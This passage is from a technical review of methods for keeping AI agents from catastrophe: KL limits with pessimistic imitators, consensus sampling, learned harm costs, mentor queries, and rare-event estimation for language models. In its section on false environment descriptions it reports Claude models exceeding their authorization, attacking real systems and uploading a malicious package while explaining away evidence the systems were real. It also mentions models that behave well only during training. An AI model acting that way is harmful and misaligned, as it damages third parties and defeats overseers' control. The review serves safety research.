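Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different reference policy, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it queries the demonstrator for an action.

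A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model never leaves the set. In that case the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator}).$$

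An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the grid's operator would never take the destructive action, any finite KL limit again rules it out. But if the operator would take it with probability $10^{-8}$, a limit of 2 nats still permits the learned policy that always takes it, because the pessimistic imitator corrects the reference policy but does not fix the weakness of KL itself.

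The imitator's probability of asking for help tends to zero over time, because the sum of the cubes of these probabilities is finite. In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It chose among about half a million models of the human agent. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left.

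Half a million models is far fewer than it would take to describe a person's behavior. When Cohen and colleagues published their paper at a conference in July 2025, the remedy was still theoretical, and nobody knew how to compute a good approximation for larger problems. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of plausible models. But they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

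Pessimism might also hold back performance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a related agent that pursues reward and asks a mentor for help. They prove that it at least approaches the mentor's performance, but give only informal arguments that it would do better.

### Requiring several models to agree

A more practical method appeared in November 2025. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models of which at least $s$ are safe, without needing to know which ones:

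1. Pick a model at random and sample a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the response fails, try again, and decline to answer after $R$ failures.

The probability of an unsafe response is then at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. This holds for every possible set of unsafe responses, so nobody has to define one. Suppose one of three models always gives a harmful response and the other two give it with probability $10^{-9}$. With $s = 2$ and $R = 10$, the probability of that response is at most $10^{-8}$, whereas a KL limit gives far weaker protection.

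The method can answer only when the safe models' likely responses overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20%, the method declines at most 35% of the time with $R = 10$. But for long texts, the overlap may be exponentially small. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over repeated calls. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts, using three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The method never returned any of those images, and with $R = 4$ it always gave an answer.

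*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a given task and excluding them. Neither method removes the problem in Theorem 1, since imitators trained on similar data might all give some probability to the same inhuman behavior, and several bad models that agree would pass.

### Learning what counts as harm

People who prefer explicit constraints can reply that designers needn't write the list themselves. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from human judgments of which of two episodes is safer, and whether each one is safe at all. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that

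$$\Pr(\text{people prefer episode 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C_2 - \hat C_1)}},$$

where $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$ are the learned costs of the two episodes.

This model is good at ranking episodes but poor at measuring how bad they are. If two episodes' costs differ by 10, it predicts that people will choose the one with the lower cost 99.995% of the time. A difference of 1,000 would hardly change the prediction, so comparisons reveal little about whether an accident is bad or disastrous. Real safety costs also tend to have heavy tails, because one violation often leads to others. Li and colleagues find that the standard model underestimates the average cost, so a dangerous policy can appear to meet its cost limit.

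Their correction trains the model to give unsafe episodes a cost above a positive margin, whereas the standard method only requires a cost above zero. They prove that this makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier, and their experiments reported better safety and reward than earlier methods. But a heavier tail isn't necessarily accurate, and the constraint still limits an expected cost. The network can only extrapolate the cost of a catastrophe that no judge has seen, so that cost may be wrong.

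### Preparing for the worst plausible model

Uncertainty about how the environment works has a similar remedy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers many theories of the world and bounds the probability of harm under the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)}{\delta\,P(\text{true theory})}.$$

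$P(i \mid \text{data})$ is the current weight of theory $i$, and the probability in the denominator is the true theory's weight before any data. A system could block any action for which the right-hand side is too high.

This can be very cautious. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1%. If a theory that predicts harm with certainty has a current weight of one in a million, the bound is 10%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the weight of every such theory has to fall to one in 100 billion. The designer no longer needs to know which theory is true, but the true theory has to be among the candidates, and every candidate has to be able to predict what counts as harm.

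### Asking before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a list of catastrophic states. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's choices.

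Asking a mentor for help isn't enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks to zero is provably nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations an agent can face into many small regions, each with its own safe action. The agent never asks in most of these regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

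The positive result assumes that the class of mentor policies is simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance $x$ apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Lx$, for some constant $L$. The agent predicts the mentor's action, but asks the mentor when it has never seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation. Its mistakes are therefore rare, and each adds little to the probability of catastrophe.

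Let $T$ be the number of steps, $n$ the number of dimensions that describe a situation, and $d$ the complexity of the class of mentor policies. Let $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measure how evenly situations are spread. The gap between the mentor's and the agent's expected probabilities of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps is then

$$O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\;T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right).$$

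The expected number of questions is

$$O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two situations that occur. As $T$ grows, both the gap and the share of steps with a question shrink to zero. The first bound covers the total risk, so it avoids the way that a fixed risk per episode builds up.

The rates are slow, though. Over a million steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is about 0.01 with one dimension and 0.52 with ten. The number of questions is about 100,000 with one dimension and 720,000 with ten. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes without resets, where the agent must also earn reward. The reward it loses relative to the mentor is

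$$O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

so the average loss per step goes to zero.

This agent needs a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. They give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the images would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct that description itself, but it needs distances that reflect it. In such cases, a good measure of familiarity already contains much of the knowledge about danger that asking for help was supposed to replace.

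### When the description is false

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Models gained unauthorized access to real systems in four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. A shield that relied on that description of the environment would have treated the upload as harmless.

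In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed the false description to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. By September, it no longer thought the incidents were mainly operational failures. It judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. One model investigated whether the internet was real and at first reached the wrong conclusion, so an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure might not have asked.

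Better specifications might still have helped. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Anthropic also believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and that kind of barrier doesn't depend on a model judging its situation correctly.

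### What would settle the disagreement

The dispute is largely about whether describing the dangers is easier than finding a reference policy that avoids them. A fair comparison would use simulated environments with hazards unknown to the designers. One team would write constraints and build shields, and another would use only a divergence limit and records of people who avoid the hazards. If the divergence limit kept the agent away from hazards that the shields repeatedly missed, that would be good evidence for the reference policy. The case for divergence limits would be much weaker if the written constraints usually covered the hazards.

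Theorem 1 suggests a second experiment. Researchers could train imitators on more and more data from demonstrators who never take a certain harmful action, then optimize an agent against each imitator with the same total KL budget. If the harmful action soon disappeared as the data grew, neural networks would be much safer reference policies than the theorem suggests. If it stayed about as common, especially in new situations, more demonstrations wouldn't solve the problem, and divergence limits would need something like the pessimistic imitator to work.

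## Whether very small probabilities can be checked

A designer who knows which states are catastrophic still has to find out how often a policy reaches them. Limits on expected cost, CVaR and the probability of catastrophe usually rely on sampled episodes, while shields and reachability methods compute their guarantees from a model of the environment. Sampling requires much less prior knowledge, but it reveals very little about events too rare to appear in the sample.

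### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. After such a record, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\log 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

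Supporting a claim of one in a million therefore requires about three million episodes without a catastrophe, which is three billion steps in the energy-grid example. If one of those episodes ends in catastrophe, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$. Retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier episodes tested only the old policy.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that thinks one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million test miles without a crash.

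Training has the same problem. A batch of episodes without a catastrophe gives an estimated cost of zero, both on average and at every CVaR level, so such a batch gives the algorithm the same signal whether $p$ is zero or one in a million.

Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They compared 50 versions from different points in training and found that reliability didn't improve steadily, so they couldn't assume the last version was the most reliable. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 versions had never failed, so the tests couldn't show which of those 36 was best.

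### Confidence and permitted risk

The statement "one in a million, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities, the permitted probability of catastrophe $p$ and the chance $\eta$ that the test wrongly accepts a policy above that limit. The test requires about $\log(1/\eta)/p$ episodes without a catastrophe. If $p$ is one in a million, cutting $\eta$ from 5% to one in a million raises this number from three million to about 14 million, whereas cutting $p$ by a factor of 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

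The same distinction applies to the May 2026 theorem of Vignola and colleagues, which concerns safety during training. With probability at least $1-2\eta$, the expected cost stays within a budget $d$ in every episode. If a catastrophe has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, $d$ is the permitted probability of catastrophe per episode. With $d$ at one in a million and $\eta$ at 1%, the designer has 98% confidence that this probability never exceeds one in a million. But the guarantee doesn't cover the other 2% of cases, so the overall probability of catastrophe in an episode could still be about 2%.

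Here too, the number of sampled models under which a policy has to be safe grows only with $\log(1/\eta)$, so raising the confidence by cutting $2\eta$ from 2% to one in a million takes about three times as many models.

A smaller $d$ is much harder to achieve. At least one sampled model has to match the true dynamics to within $\zeta$, and the proof requires

$$\zeta < \frac{\sigma\,\Delta}{\sqrt{m}\;T^2\,C_{\max}},$$

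where $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise in the dynamics, $m$ the number of state dimensions, $T$ the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step. $\Delta$ is the safety margin of the policies known to be safe at the start, which can't exceed $d$. With 1,000 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a $d$ of one in a million, the model's error has to be less than a trillionth of the noise. The number of models that the proof requires also grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, and exponentially with the number of dimensions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice, but their experiments didn't involve one-in-a-million events.

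### Making failures more common

Importance sampling gets around the $3/n$ limit by drawing episodes from a distribution $Q$ in which failures are common, then correcting for the change:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is a failure}\}\right],$$

where $P$ is the original distribution.

Suppose the grid's policy takes the destructive action in one of every 100,000 visits to the critical state, so $p$ is one in a million. In a simulator, a tester can make it take the action in half of its visits. About 50 of 1,000 episodes then end in catastrophe, and each is given a weight of $10^{-5}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. The estimate of $p$ is $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-5}/1000$, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million episodes to be as accurate.

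However, the tester had to know which action to make more common. If the policy had a second, equally likely route to catastrophe that the tester did not make more common, that route would almost certainly not appear in 1,000 episodes. The estimate would then be half the true value, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to language models. To make harmful answers more likely, they add a vector to a model's internal activations. They can also mix the altered model with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words, which keeps the sampling distribution close to the original model's and the importance weights moderate. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They needed only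 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their ordinary samples also show that testing one answer per question can miss many harmful answers. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

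The smallest estimates are harder to trust. For one question, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. If that second model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate could never fall much below one in 10,000, however safe the tested model was.

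Multilevel splitting is another form of rare-event simulation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe it as replacing one very rare event with a sequence of more frequent ones. The tester needs a score $S$ that rises as failure gets closer, and a series of thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K$ that ends at failure. With $L_0 = -\infty$,

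$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1}).$$

One runs, say, 1,000 simulations, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, makes randomly varied copies of them that score no lower than the lowest of those 100, and repeats. Since each stage has a probability of one in ten, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event after about 6,000 simulations. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 23% of the estimated probability.

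Splitting doesn't work if the score doesn't change before a catastrophe. The grid example has no near misses, so a score based on the agent's behaviour has no intermediate levels.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues also had only a yes-or-no failure signal, which they thought ruled out such classical methods. They instead used earlier versions of the same agent, because these failed more often. They used the training records to teach a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions.

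To find a failure, they repeatedly drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, until it failed. To estimate $p$, they sampled starting conditions in proportion to their normal probability times roughly the square root of the predicted risk, then reweighted the results. The table compares this guided testing with random testing. Figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence.

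| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random | Guided | Episodes to estimate $p$, random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guidance helped much less with estimating $p$ than with finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to make the humanoid fall, while the guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

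The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. If a fault appears only late in training, or only in a more capable agent, the predictor may have no examples to learn from. A search that finds no failures also doesn't put an upper limit on $p$. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

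### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Evaluations can also record how close each case came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, even if the behaviour didn't occur in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. From extreme value theory, they expect that for large $n$,

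$$\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx A - B \log n.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$, it reaches 4.1 at one query in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%.

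Most of the tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and measured the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. When 900 queries were used to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across a wider set of such forecasts, 72% were that close, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores.

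The extrapolation was tested over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. The forecast also fails if the tail changes shape. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers the harmful behaviour. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has only about a 2% chance of including such a query, and the ten highest probabilities may not reveal that the phrase exists.

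### Estimating outputs that never appear

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model outputs a particular next token on random inputs. They used small models with up to four layers, and tokens whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

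Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients guiding the search for inputs that produce the token. Another, activation extrapolation, split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated these as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs. The 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counted how many would produce the token. This didn't require finding any input that produces it. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

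Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't rely on search. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so an estimate based on search would be zero. But one can treat the function's output as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output as $2^{-256}$.

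Wu and Hilton adjusted their methods' estimates before scoring them, using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu scored unadjusted estimates on the same kind of test. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations tended to produce overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations, was closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Recombination scored better when they penalized underestimates heavily. That penalty seems right for catastrophes, because an estimate of zero could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system.

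Parulekar and Liu don't regard their estimates as guarantees of safety. Splitting can find activations that no real input produces, and their tests used only small models and random tokens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling for wide, untrained networks. It suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. That would address the missing training signal, if the method can work on trained networks.

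### When deployment differs from testing

All these estimates apply only to the distribution the tester chose. If deployment can make an episode up to 1,000 times as likely as it was in testing, a probability of one in a million in testing could be as high as one in 1,000 in deployment.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use 30% of the reworded questions to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. But they split the questions at random, so both groups came from the same distribution, while questions from users who deliberately look for weaknesses would come from a different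 one.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This could even expose a model that looks for signs of deployment and behaves well only during training. But if some inputs are a billion times rarer in the wide distribution than in deployment, guaranteeing a deployment risk of at most one in a million requires showing that the risk on the wide distribution is at most $10^{-15}$. That is a million times smaller than the probability of the rarest outputs in their experiments.

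### What a proof leaves to check

A proof based on a model covers every state in the model, so it doesn't need three million clean episodes. The model can also make testing more efficient. If, according to the model, only one action in the grid's critical state can cause a catastrophe, a tester can start every test in that state. The agent reaches it in a tenth of episodes, so a $p$ of one in a million corresponds to one destructive action in 100,000 visits. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about 300,000 clean one-step tests, instead of three billion steps. If the policy is a neural network and the critical state is a single known input, the tester can read the action's probability from the network's output.

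Someone still has to check that the model is right, and the $3/n$ limit applies there too. For an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions in each, ruling out unseen transitions more likely than one in a million would take at least 30 billion samples. Engineers can avoid some of this work if they know why a transition can't happen, such as when a hardware lock keeps the agent from sending the destructive command. They then have to check the lock and the sensors the shield uses to identify the system's state.

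Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits a route to catastrophe, and that the agent would take such a route in one of every 1,000 episodes. The overall probability of catastrophe is then one in 100,000 per episode, even though it is zero according to the proof. About 3,000 episodes in the real environment without a catastrophe would be good evidence that the model omits no route the agent takes that often. Ruling out a route that the agent takes once in a million episodes would again require three million.
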